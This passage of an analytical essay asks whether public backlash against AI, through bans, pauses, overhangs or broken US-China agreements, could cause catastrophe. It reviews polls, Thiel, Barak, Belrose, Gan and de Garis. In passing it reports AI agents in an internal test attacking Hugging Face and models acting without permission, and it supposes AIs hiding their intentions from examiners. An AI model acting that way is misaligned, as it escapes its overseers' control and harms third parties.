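Opinion about the pace of AI seems to be dividing by party in the same way. In YouGov's poll, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Four months later, AP-NORC found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought so. The pollsters' methods may explain part of the difference, but *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by then the heads of some AI companies had called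 for a slowdown and President Trump had opposed one. Republicans' answers may have reflected their views of Trump as much as their views of AI.

Some opposition has little to do with pace, jobs, accidents or distrust. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their greatest concern, 24 per cent named blackouts and 21 per cent named job loss. People who oppose a data centre because of electricity costs or blackouts might oppose an aluminium smelter just as strongly. Faster growth in AI probably means more data centres, but a slow build-out could cause the same local disputes.

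### Differences between countries

Opinion of AI varies between countries, even though much the same models are available in most of the world and improve at the same rate everywhere. This suggests that the pace of progress does not decide how people feel about AI. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries and found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. On average, 51 per cent of people said that products using AI excited them and 50 per cent that such products made them nervous. In Britain, the figures were 29 and 62 per cent, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*.

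Gallup found even more optimism, with more adults feeling positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it polled (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Many of the optimists probably still expect some harm. A Pew survey, also of 37 countries, found that more people were pessimistic than optimistic about AI's effect on jobs (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

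Trust in government may explain part of the pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asian countries are consistently among the most optimistic about AI and the most willing to trust their own governments to regulate it. Their economies have also grown quickly within living memory, so people may have learned to associate new technology with rising incomes. The surveys cannot separate these explanations, but in neither case would people be reacting to the pace of AI progress.

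### From opinion to restriction

Americans could act on their unease in the midterm elections of November 2026, when candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and utility bills that voters blamed on data centres. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), describes AI as a newly prominent issue and expects it to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

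Transformer, a publication about AI policy, is more cautious in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). It concludes that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and those that favoured safety did well, and it considers strong AI legislation much more likely as a result.

The two readings are compatible, because politicians often respond to an issue that decided few votes if they think it could decide more next time. But neither reading shows that people were voting against rapid progress. Complaints about bills, jobs and children are about how AI affects people, and a candidate could address all of them without limiting how quickly models improve.

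Two lawsuits that month concerned frontier AI development more directly. On 12 November nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, Claims Journal reported. They want to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. They seem to object mainly to how capable the models are, since a dangerous model would be no more acceptable to them if it arrived slowly. Four days later California sued OpenAI in response to an accident, the Hugging Face attack, which the state considers a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

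So far the backlash has produced more pressure than binding restrictions. A lawsuit restrains a company only if a court orders it to do something or the company settles. Democrats do not take control of Congress until January 2027, and any bill they pass will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, which would almost certainly require Republican votes. Local governments can refuse permission for a data centre much sooner, but the company can often build it elsewhere.

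The delay is a problem for the precondition argument. American concern about AI jumped in 2023, but more than three years later it has still not produced a national limit on the pace of development. A backlash this slow might arrive too late to affect the most dangerous period. It could also lead to binding limits suddenly, if mass unemployment or a serious accident gave politicians a reason to act on views that most voters already hold.

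## A lasting ban, stagnation and world government

If public anger leads to strict limits on AI, governments might enforce them successfully and never lift them. This is one way a backlash could produce the worst outcome, as premise 3 requires. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, is the best-known person to worry about it. He fears that people who dread new technology will accept a world government that ends progress and that nobody can remove. Thiel presents this as a theory about the Antichrist, and the religious prophecy has received more attention than his political argument.

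### Thiel's argument

Thiel accepts that technology could destroy the world. Nuclear weapons made this possible, and he also takes fears about engineered diseases and AI seriously. In a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024, he discussed two novelists of the early 1900s who each imagined a world dictator but couldn't explain how he came to power, beyond his hypnotic speeches. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb filled this "plot hole", because a leader who talked constantly about the end of the world could now frighten people into submission.

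A government enforcing a lasting ban would have to cover the whole world, since a single country that went on developing the banned technology would defeat the purpose. It would also have to watch everyone. Thiel draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2019 that preventing cheap and devastating technologies from spreading might require global governance and very effective policing. To stop people from programming AI, Thiel says, a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". He compares it to an East Germany without an exit, because it would have no rivals and its subjects would have nowhere to flee.

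He expects such a world to become crueller. When an economy stops growing, people can get more only by taking it from others, so politics turns nasty and governments become more totalitarian. He therefore says of dangerous technologies that "it's even more dangerous not to do them". The world government might also fail to prevent the disaster that justified it, because an AI could still go wrong under its rule.

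Thiel thinks this process has already begun. In June 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that America's drug and nuclear regulators in effect regulate the whole world, because other countries defer to them. He also said that without AI there would be almost no technological progress. According to d'Ancona, in *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, Thiel asked people in the same interview who list existential risks to add a totalitarian world state as "another type of a bad singularity".

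Thiel gave the religious version in four private lectures in San Francisco that autumn. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that he called himself a "small-o orthodox Christian" and described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He called Bostrom, the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt to advanced AI, the Antichrist's "legionnaires", but he did not say who the Antichrist is. He thinks the Antichrist can be a person, a type or a system, and has said he doesn't know how literally to take the biblical accounts.

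Much of Thiel's reading rests on a verse in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, from which he takes the Antichrist's slogan, "peace and safety". Michaelson, in *Peter Thiel's Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*, objects that the verse doesn't mention the Antichrist. It describes people who reassure themselves just before destruction surprises them. On that interpretation, the verse is a better warning to people who dismiss the dangers of AI than to people who dwell on them.

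Thiel and his friend Sam Wolfe published the political argument in *Voyages to the End of the World* (2025), a *First Things* essay on four works of fiction. One is the Japanese comic *One Piece*, in which a World Government has ruled for eight hundred years and suppresses an older, more advanced technology. Thiel and Wolfe reject the choice of "Antichrist or Armageddon" and hope for a third way.

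Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026, and by July he and Wolfe had published a second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, in First Things. It is about Pope Benedict XVI, and they claim that he believed he was living in the end times. The essay mentions AI once, in a list of things that young people fear. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, nevertheless describes it as a portrait of a technocrat who uses fears about AI to justify sweeping powers.

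### The argument without the prophecy

In secular terms, Thiel's argument is that fear leads people to create a global authority that stops progress and can't be removed. Someone can worry about a permanent world dictatorship of this kind without believing in the Antichrist.

The years after 1945 are the best test of whether fear produces a world government, because the danger was real and people were frightened. A 1946 film, *One World or None*, presented international control of atomic energy as a matter of life and death. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb, agreed that there could be no lasting peace without world government, but none followed. Thiel and Wolfe mention this only briefly, writing that the Cold War "threw a curtain" over the project. But the Cold War is the main evidence against them. It suggests that rivals may fear each other as much as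 they fear a technology, since the two countries with the most to fear from nuclear weapons were also the least willing to share a government.

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a similar objection when he interviewed Thiel for Conversations with Tyler in February 2024. Cowen considered disorder a much greater risk than a world state, since he couldn't imagine China taking over India or any single power ruling the Middle East. Thiel replied that he would have leaned the same way after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when he expected terrorism everywhere, but the attacks were instead followed by the Patriot Act and close monitoring of people's money.

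The Patriot Act is a fair example of fear leading to surveillance, but not of world government, because an elected national legislature passed it. Thiel's other examples, such as tax treaties, sanctions and the SWIFT network that banks use for international payments, depend on American power and on agreements between states. If rules can spread that way, people who want to restrict a technology have less need for a world government. When Cowen asked what evidence would show whether the West was managing to muddle through, Thiel answered that he didn't think the question was really empirical.

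His claim that nobody could remove a world government is more persuasive. Dictatorships have often fallen because foreign armies defeated them or because their subjects could see that people lived better across the border, and a world state would face neither threat. But it would need powerful tools to control billions of people, and AI could be the best of them, because AI systems might not refuse orders as human police and soldiers sometimes do. In a 2025 exchange quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might use the surveillance and military technology Thiel was funding. A dictator who enforced a ban on advanced AI would have to rule without it or break the ban. This is only partly reassuring, because existing technology, such as face recognition, may already be enough for a very intrusive state.

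Thiel describes the link between stagnation and tyranny as an intuition. Japan's economy has grown slowly since the early 1990s, and the country has remained a peaceful democracy. Japan did still grow, and it could benefit from other countries' inventions, but its experience suggests that any slide into tyranny would take a long time.

Banning AI would stop progress in general only if little else were advancing, as Thiel believes. But he told Douthat that AI is probably about as important as the internet was in the late 1990s and may not be enough to end the stagnation. If so, the world was already stagnating without a ban, and a ban would make less difference than his argument requires.

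He also tells people to worry more about the Antichrist than about Armageddon because nobody worries about the Antichrist. This is a poor way to compare the two dangers. Extra attention may help more where a danger is neglected, but neglect isn't evidence that the danger is more likely. The neglect is also less complete than he suggests. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists "authoritarian lock-in" among the main catastrophic risks from AI, alongside loss of control, misuse and war. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

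Lichtenberg points out that Thiel's theory has him condemning the people who would regulate the companies he invests in. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't make the theory wrong. Lichtenberg's more serious complaint is that once regulators are seen as servants of the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is sensible. As Michaelson writes, wanting some caution about a technology is different from wanting to stop all science.

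### A future that is "short and grim"

Stagnation might be disastrous even without a tyrant. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2023 that if humanity never got AI, he expected the future to be "short and grim". He thought humanity would most likely kill itself with synthetic biology. If it didn't, he expected the world to become poorer and its institutions weaker because of economic stagnation, growing illiberalism, collapsing birth rates and what he called dysgenics, a genetic decline in the population.

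He doesn't normally worry about these problems, because they would take a few generations to become critical and he expects new technology to transform the situation first. A ban would remove that solution. The only other technology he thinks could have such an effect is genetic enhancement, which he considers even easier to ban.

Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent, and the chance that we "end up dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a hundred years without AI at more than 50 per cent. He wrote that this comparison didn't oblige him to become an accelerationist, because short and carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer while adding little to the risk of social collapse. He also thought it silly to worry that a pause would lead to a world dictatorship. He argued that international treaties usually fail because countries don't sign or obey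 them, and that voters who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it interfered with their laptops.

Alexander shares Thiel's fear of stagnation but disagrees about how it would happen. Alexander's forecast is also hard to check. It combines several slow trends, none of them caused by the absence of AI, and assumes that people would mostly fail to deal with them even if they had a century to do it.

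### Would a ban need a police state?

Others in the same 2023 debate thought a ban could last, but only with terrible consequences. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, wrote that the global government needed to enforce a worldwide ban would greatly increase the risk of "permanent tyranny". She didn't develop the point but referred readers to Matthew Barnett, another participant, who had.

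Barnett gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. A legislature might pass such a ban deliberately, or regulators might make the rules so strict that nobody could comply. A temporary pause might also become permanent, just as Germany's nuclear phase-out after Fukushima began as a three-month moratorium. Barnett thought an AI pause would probably become permanent if companies had to prove their systems safe before it could end, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination.

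Barnett doubted that anything short of a world government could keep the ban in force. Governments would like to abolish tax havens, but the havens survive because each of them profits from offering low taxes. A country that developed advanced AI while others abstained might gain far more than any tax haven does. A world government might have to go to war with countries that refused to join. Even after it lifted the ban, the habits of a police state could persist, just as communist rule still influences how people vote in eastern Germany.

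Thiel argues that a world state is already forming, citing how difficult it has become to hide money from the tax authorities. Barnett sees the survival of tax havens as a sign that countries cannot cooperate without a world state. Both have some evidence, and the most likely conclusion is that countries can cooperate well enough to make tax evasion difficult but not to stop it.

### Technologies that people restricted

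Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that people chose not to develop, replied that people who make the police-state argument ignore how such restrictions usually work. He argues that the United States built little nuclear power in the 45 years after 1978 because an ordinary regulator gradually made new plants uneconomic, without disrupting daily life. Someone who had learned in 1978 how little would be built might have guessed that a war, an economic collapse or an oppressive world authority was to blame. Heninger's other examples include weapons, medicine and climate engineering.

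| Technology | What held it back | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the US | Increasingly strict regulation | Very few new plants, although other industries kept growing |
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | Opposition from scientists and activists, without an explicit ban | Little research, even on a small scale |
| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines | Medical regulation | Almost none take place |
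| Genetic modification of human embryos | Laws and professional norms | One researcher in China did it and went to prison |
| Nuclear weapons | Treaties and test bans | About ten countries have them; the largest explosion was in 1961 |
| Biological weapons | A treaty and a strong taboo | No country admits to a programme, but the Soviet Union ran a secret one |

None of these restrictions needed a police state. Heninger's explanation is that most advances in an industry come from a few places with skilled workers, investors and reliable laws. When regulation shuts down the industry in one of them, the work often doesn't move elsewhere. Other countries can copy a finished technology fairly easily, but they find it much harder to invent one without the leading centre. Restrictions in one or two important countries can therefore slow progress everywhere.

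The cases vary in quality. Regulation was only one of several reasons for the decline of American nuclear power, and Heninger himself regards the record on nuclear weapons as mixed. Most of the technologies also had substitutes, such as coal for nuclear power, and few people lost money because solar geoengineering wasn't pursued. The expected profits from AI are far larger. Heninger answered that policymakers can't be sure of this, since promoters of every new technology make similar promises. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2023, because AI now writes most of the code at a company like Anthropic.

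Heninger and Barnett disagree less than they appear to. Barnett accepts that ordinary regulation might hold AI back for 50 years but thinks a thousand years would require something more drastic. Heninger doubts that even a police state would last that long, because any institution has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping. No historical example can settle whether one could last a thousand years.

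### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

AI differs from nuclear power in a way that supports Barnett's argument. A reactor stays large and expensive, but the cost of training an AI model to a given level falls every year because chips get cheaper and better algorithms need less computing. Barnett assumed that the price of computing halves every two to three years. He also cited a very uncertain estimate from computer vision that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result about every nine months.

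Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train when a ban begins. If only chips improve, with prices halving every two and a half years, the cost falls to about $60 million after ten years. A government could probably still find most of the groups able to spend that much on computing. If algorithms also keep improving at the rate Barnett cited, the cost falls to about $6,000 in the same period, and enforcing the ban might mean watching what people do on their own computers.

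The amount of surveillance a ban would need therefore depends heavily on whether algorithms would keep improving while it was in force. Heninger expected algorithmic progress to slow dramatically because investors and talented researchers would move to other industries. A ban on large experiments would slow it further if new methods have to be tested at the scale of the largest models. Barnett thought much of the progress came from small projects and from ideas that researchers publish freely, which a government could stop only by restricting speech. His case is stronger now because existing AI models can do some of the research. Unless the ban also covered the use of these models, a small group could continue the research with very little human help.

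Hardware is easier to control. Only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of chip production, so a government could inspect factories and data centres instead of monitoring what people type. This would work best while dangerous models still required enormous numbers of chips. A ban lasting centuries would also have to stop chips from improving or keep lowering the limit on how much computing power people could own.

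Secret programmes also matter more for AI. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme violated a treaty without destroying the world, but a single hidden project that built an uncontrollable AI might destroy it. People who only want to delay dangerous AI can tolerate some cheating, but people who think one uncontrollable AI would kill everyone have a reason to demand near-perfect enforcement. Thiel's fear therefore applies mainly to the second group, and only if a ban holds.

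### Fast growth and the cost of a ban

The precondition argument assumes that such a ban would depend on fast growth in AI, but most of the evidence suggests that it would not. Opponents blocked geoengineering research before anyone had deployed the technology. Thiel believes that progress outside computing has been slow for decades, yet he thinks a world state is already taking shape. Barnett noted in 2023 that calls for strict regulation had become common as AI improved, and he expected more as it grew more powerful. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* likewise suggests that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. Both expectations are based more on AI's capabilities than on how quickly it gained them.

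Speed could still affect the kind of ban. A government with twenty years to write rules could adjust them as it learned, while a frightened one might grant itself emergency powers within weeks. But if a permanent ban is one of the worst outcomes, premise 4 is false, because slow progress could also lead to such a ban.

It is also unclear that a lasting ban would be worse than what it prevents. Alexander gives a 20 per cent chance that AI destroys the world and a 50 per cent chance of a bad future without it, but the second figure includes national decline from which countries can recover. If fewer than two-fifths of those bad futures were permanent, the chance of lasting catastrophe without AI would be below 20 per cent, and AI would be the greater danger on his own numbers. This comparison leaves out the cures and wealth that a ban would forgo, which could matter a great deal to people alive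 today.

Even Barnett agreed that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent. He opposed a long ban because he thought the arguments that a catastrophe was coming were abstract and had little support from the behaviour of real systems. The attack on Hugging Face has since provided some evidence from real systems, though it is far from proof. A ban that required permanent surveillance of everyone might be worse than a serious risk of extinction, especially if the danger from AI turned out to be small. It would be hard to say the same of a ban that relied on inspecting chip factories and that legislatures could repeal, although it would have major drawbacks.

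## Restrictions that do not hold

Few bans are both worldwide and permanent. A backlash is more likely to lead to rules that cover only some countries or uses of AI, that companies find ways around, or that a later government repeals. These weaker rules could create their own dangers by moving the most capable systems out of public view, or by letting computing power build up until the rules end and companies use all of it at once.

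### Barak's scenario, link by link

Barak's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* gives the fullest account of how a partial restriction could end in war, in eight steps.

| Link | Does it need fast growth in AI? | Does it need a backlash? |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy job losses that people blame on AI | Not strictly, though sudden losses are harder to absorb | No |
| Public opinion sours | No | No, but it makes one likely |
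| Data centre construction slows | No | Yes, unless money or electricity runs short |
| Computing power becomes scarce | No, though fast-growing demand would make it worse | No, though a backlash would make it worse |
| Terrorists use AI in a serious attack | No, only a high enough capability level | No |
| The US government bars new models from general release | No, though surprise makes panic likelier | Yes, the ban is one |
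| The United States and China develop AI in secret | No | No, but the ban makes it much more likely |
| One side strikes first | Yes | No |

The pace of AI progress matters most at the end. A temporary lead is worth a war only if a few months of progress can change the balance of power. If AI advanced slowly, a country six months ahead would have slightly better weapons and little reason to hurry.

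But slower data centre construction should make AI advance more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats growth in computing power and growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete as proportional, so if one halves, so does the other. In Barak's scenario, something must therefore speed AI up again, and the ban on general release could do so. In Gan's model of an AI company, 45 per cent of computing power serves customers and 50 per cent goes to making models more capable. Research speed rises with the square root of the computing power used for it. If the ban led the company to move the computing power that serves customers into research, research would go about 38 per cent faster, or could keep its original speed with little more than half the computers. The company would lose its revenue, so the government would probably have to pay.

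A government frightened by a terrorist attack would naturally restrict what terrorists can buy. In Barak's scenario, companies stop selling new models but keep training them. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would do almost the reverse. It would make companies spend all their computing power on serving customers, so they could sell their existing models but not train better ones.

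Outsiders then learn what the secret models can do only from rumours and one or two cases in which a model acts in the outside world without permission. This part is no longer very speculative, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test at OpenAI.

The final strike is less convincing. Barak's own comparison is the race for the hydrogen bomb, in which neither side attacked the other. A country that struck first would have to believe that its AI and robots could stop nuclear retaliation. But Barak also suggests that a nuclear power might use its arsenal before an opponent's defences made it worthless, which would give the country that was falling behind a reason to strike too.

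Long chains are also improbable. If each of the eight links had an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole chain would have a 17 per cent chance. This doesn't refute Barak, who offers the scenario only as an example and expects a bad outcome to have many causes. He compares such an outcome to the First World War, which became a four-year global conflict that none of the participants intended. If he is right, preventing the backlash would remove only one of the causes.

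Barak writes that his opinions are not those of OpenAI, his employer. He argues that companies should keep releasing their best models widely, which is also how OpenAI makes money. Readers may want to discount his enthusiasm for wide release a little, but he also says governments should consider a pause they can verify.

### Swings in policy

Barak also worries about wild swings between rapid deployment and restriction. In the worst case, he writes, public opposition blocks self-driving cars and the use of AI in hospitals while armies hurry to adopt autonomous weapons. This could happen because the public has more influence over products it buys than over weapons that governments develop in secret.

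Restrictions introduced after an accident come under pressure when a rival makes progress. AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies are four to eight months behind American ones but would need about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. If only the United States slowed down, it would therefore have about a year before the pressure to reverse course became intense. The organisation finds this reassuring, since the country could speed up again in time. But companies that expect a reversal will prepare for it, perhaps by stockpiling AI-generated training data or working on whatever the rules still permit, so that they can move quickly once the restriction ends.

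### A three-year freeze

An overhang is a stock of unused chips, data or know-how that lets capabilities jump when a restriction ends. Suppose a government bans companies from training better models, then lifts the ban in a single day three years later. Meanwhile, the price of computing halves every two and a half years, better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every nine months, and the amount companies are willing to spend on their largest training run doubles every year.

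| What improves during the ban | Factor after three years | Factor if the ban drives away money and researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Methods | 16 | 2 |
| Spending | 8 | 1 |
| All three multiplied | about 290 | about 3 |

If the three-year ban stops only the training of new models, the first training run after it is effectively 290 times as large as the last one before it. In the right-hand column, chips improve at half the usual rate, methods at a quarter of it, and budgets stay flat, so the first run is only three times as large. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* estimated a factor of 32,000 for the same three years by assuming that chips become four times as good every year and methods improve just as quickly. Estimates of overhang thus depend almost entirely on what else the ban slows down.

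We can't tell from a bigger training run how much sooner dangerous capabilities would arrive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the 18-month stretch of AI progress from Gan's earlier model. In the model, a company's computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. If the company pauses for three years at the start, it covers the whole stretch in 3.6 months once it resumes.

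| Length of pause (months) | Time to cover the stretch afterwards (months) | Delay in reaching the end (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 0 |
| 12 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| 24 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| 36 | 3.6 | 21.6 |

The three-year pause still delays the end by almost two years. But it leaves very little time with the strongest models, because modeled progress is fastest near the end. The second half of the stretch takes about three months without a pause and less than four weeks after the three-year pause. A four-month outside review would begin before the stretch and finish after it.

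An overhang can nevertheless reduce risk. In his earlier paper, Gan considers a one-year pause during which safety researchers learn nothing. If the pause comes at the start, the probability of catastrophe falls by almost 5 percentage points from 75 per cent, because the company waits while its model is fairly harmless and then uses its extra computers to hurry through the stages at which models are dangerous to operate. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the company then spends it with a model that is already dangerous.

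This result depends on the assumption that haste doesn't make the steps between models more dangerous. If it does, a fast restart could add more risk than it removes.

### Belrose's case against a pause

Belrose made the overhang argument in *AI pause will likely backfire*, during a debate in 2023 when GPT-4 was among the most capable models. She assumed that any realistic pause would leave out some countries and not cover hardware. Researchers who cared little about safety would move to the countries outside the pause, or illegally use computers located there. As those countries caught up, pressure would build to end the pause quickly, and its sudden end would produce the jump in capabilities that safety researchers feared.

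She also thought existing models would become more capable during a pause. With cheaper computing, a model can produce many attempts at a problem, compare them and check its own work, and a ban on training does not prevent this.

Belrose thought a pause could start a war, because the countries that had paused would be tempted to attack those that had not. She quoted Yudkowsky as saying that governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Her scenario requires only a group of states that believe a rival's research could kill everyone, without the job losses or terrorist attack in Barak's.

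Nobody imposed the pause, so her predictions about it remain untested. Her view that researchers need capable models to study has held up well, and Amodei now says much the same about 2023. She also believed that progress would be gradual if people left it alone, but it has sped up without any pause, and AI systems now do part of the research. This weakens the overhang argument, because a sudden jump after a pause is less of a drawback if progress without one is already very fast.

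### Replies to the overhang argument

A pause could cover hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips. If inspectors know where the chips are, companies can't easily use them in secret. But companies could still use all their chips once the agreement ended, so preventing an overhang would also require limits on how many chips factories make.

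A jump is not certain either. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress. He found no good example of a technology that an outside event had halted while its main input kept improving, and that then jumped back to its old trend. The closest was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963 while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Then somebody put a jet engine in a car, and the record rose rapidly for two years without quite reaching the old trend.

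Heninger suggests that people who win a temporary ban can usually get it extended, and that the investors and researchers who leave during a ban may not all come back. Demand for chips would also fall if AI companies stopped buying them. A commenter on the forum version of the essay, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, offered the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as a counterexample. The treaties restricted battleships until 1936, and the commenter counted 10 new battleships and 141 aircraft carriers built afterwards. The Second World War explains most of that shipbuilding, but a military emergency is also when governments would be most likely to abandon limits on AI.

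If temporary bans usually become permanent, a sudden release is unlikely, but the danger of lasting stagnation is greater. Critics of a pause can't treat both outcomes as likely. AI may be unusual because a foreign rival could force a government to lift a ban it would otherwise have extended.

Heninger's point about falling demand is weaker than it was in 2023, because companies would keep buying chips to run the models they already have. They could use those chips for training as soon as a ban ended. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that new data centres and chip plants take a long time to build, so better chips that nobody has yet manufactured are a smaller worry.

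A pause might be worthwhile even if it creates a real overhang. *Against argument from overhang risk* points out that a pause delays dangerous AI directly, whereas the jump afterwards is a side effect that may or may not cancel the benefit. If the most dangerous stretch would have lasted only a couple of years without a pause, companies would have to use up the overhang within months for researchers to lose much time with advanced models. Gan's figure of 3.6 months suggests that this is possible after a long pause, though his model leaves out any loss of investors and researchers. With a one-year pause, researchers would lose much less time, since they would still have 11 of the original 18 months.

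The argument therefore applies more to how a pause should end than to whether one should start. A government could avoid most of the jump by letting companies resume in stages, provided that no rival was about to overtake them.

### Agreements that weaken with time

An agreement between the United States and China would remove much of the pressure to resume in a hurry. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the two countries to jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that both could inspect. The project expects they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The countries would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

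Alexander thinks the biggest risk of moving too slowly is that the agreement would collapse. He notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026 after being suspended in 2023. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the Plan A team's own analysis found a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. After a collapse, both countries could race very fast using the computing power they had accumulated. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence.

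Gan shows how such an agreement could weaken even if both sides kept to it. Suppose the weaker country is six months behind when both sides pause. If it cheats immediately, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the other stopped. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs only 8.6 months, because it has more computers by then, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough when the agreement begins but too slow a year later.

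Better inspections cost more, and neither country will pay more for them than it expects to gain from cooperating. In Gan's example, cooperation can last for about 19 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, cooperation would be impossible from the start. If it cost half as much, cooperation could last for almost 32 months, which is still less than the five years Plan A's pause is supposed to last. Gan had no evidence for the values he gave to survival and strategic control, so the link between monitoring costs and the length of cooperation deserves more confidence than the specific numbers of months.

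Cheating would not necessarily win the race. In a three-year pause, a weaker country that cheated from the start would overtake the stronger one, but the stronger one would still reach the final level first if it resumed on schedule. Cheating benefits a country only if it can do something decisive with a temporary lead, which Barak's first strike also requires.

### De Garis's war

In these scenarios, a restriction makes AI or the rivalry over it more dangerous. In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis predicts that the conflict over whether to build advanced AI will kill billions. This is the purest form of the precondition argument, because the machines need not harm anyone.

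De Garis, who worked on building artificial brains, calls godlike machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. "Cosmists" want to build them and see doing so as a kind of scientific religion. "Terrans" want to prevent this because they fear the machines would exterminate humanity. "Cyborgs" hope to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains, and the Terrans regard them as Cosmists.

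As robots get smarter each year, the camps form political parties, and then people start assassinating executives and sabotaging factories. The Terrans know they must act before the artilects are too powerful to defeat, and they judge that killing a few million Cosmists is better than risking everyone's lives. They seize the world government in a coup and start a purge. The Cosmists have read the Terrans' arguments and armed themselves, so the purge becomes a war.

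De Garis bases his belief that the two camps are evenly matched partly on votes he held after his talks. Audiences usually split between 60/40 and 40/60 on whether to build artilects despite the danger. But people who attend such talks are not typical, and he adds that most people, himself included, are deeply ambivalent. He expects the even split to make the conflict more bitter, but people who can see both sides are unlikely to kill for one of them. American opinion is not evenly divided today either, since most adults think AI is developing too fast.

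His account of how the camps would arm is inconsistent. He expects the American and Chinese militaries to be committed to Cosmism because neither can let the other get ahead. The Terrans would then be civilians facing the two strongest armies in the world. He tries to solve this problem by supposing that the Terrans could capture a world government, which he thinks will probably exist by mid-century. But if the two powers had merged their governments, their militaries would no longer have the rivalry that made them Cosmists.

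A war between states is easier to imagine, because the opponents of AI would have an army without needing a coup. One country could attack another's data centres, as Belrose feared. The war could begin with a single airstrike and might well stop there, although an attack on a nuclear power could escalate.

De Garis also treats the dispute as a choice between building artilects and never building them, although governments can bargain over how capable AI should become and when, as Plan A proposes. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) summarises an earlier version of de Garis's forecast in which the Cosmists leave Earth to the Terrans, so de Garis did not always think that the two sides had to fight.

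The estimate of billions of deaths comes from extending a curve through three earlier conflicts: the Napoleonic Wars with 1 million deaths, the First World War with 20 million and the Second with 50 to 100 million. Three points chosen because they were exceptionally deadly can't establish a trend, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. Modern weapons could kill billions, but the curve doesn't show whether anyone will use them.

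The war also doesn't depend much on pace. In de Garis's scenario, machines improve over most of a century, and the Terrans attack because the machines are about to reach a dangerous level. Faster progress would give the two sides less time to reach a settlement, but slow progress to the same level could lead to the same war. De Garis doesn't accept premise 4 either. His Terrans fight because they believe artilects might exterminate humanity if nobody stops them, and he considers that a real possibility.

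## Backlash as a protection

De Garis's Terrans go to war because they see no peaceful way to stop the machines. If ordinary politics could stop dangerous AI, then, contrary to premise 3, a backlash would prevent the worst outcome rather than cause it. Writers who take this view disagree mainly about what would frighten or anger people enough to cause a backlash.

### Accidents as warning shots

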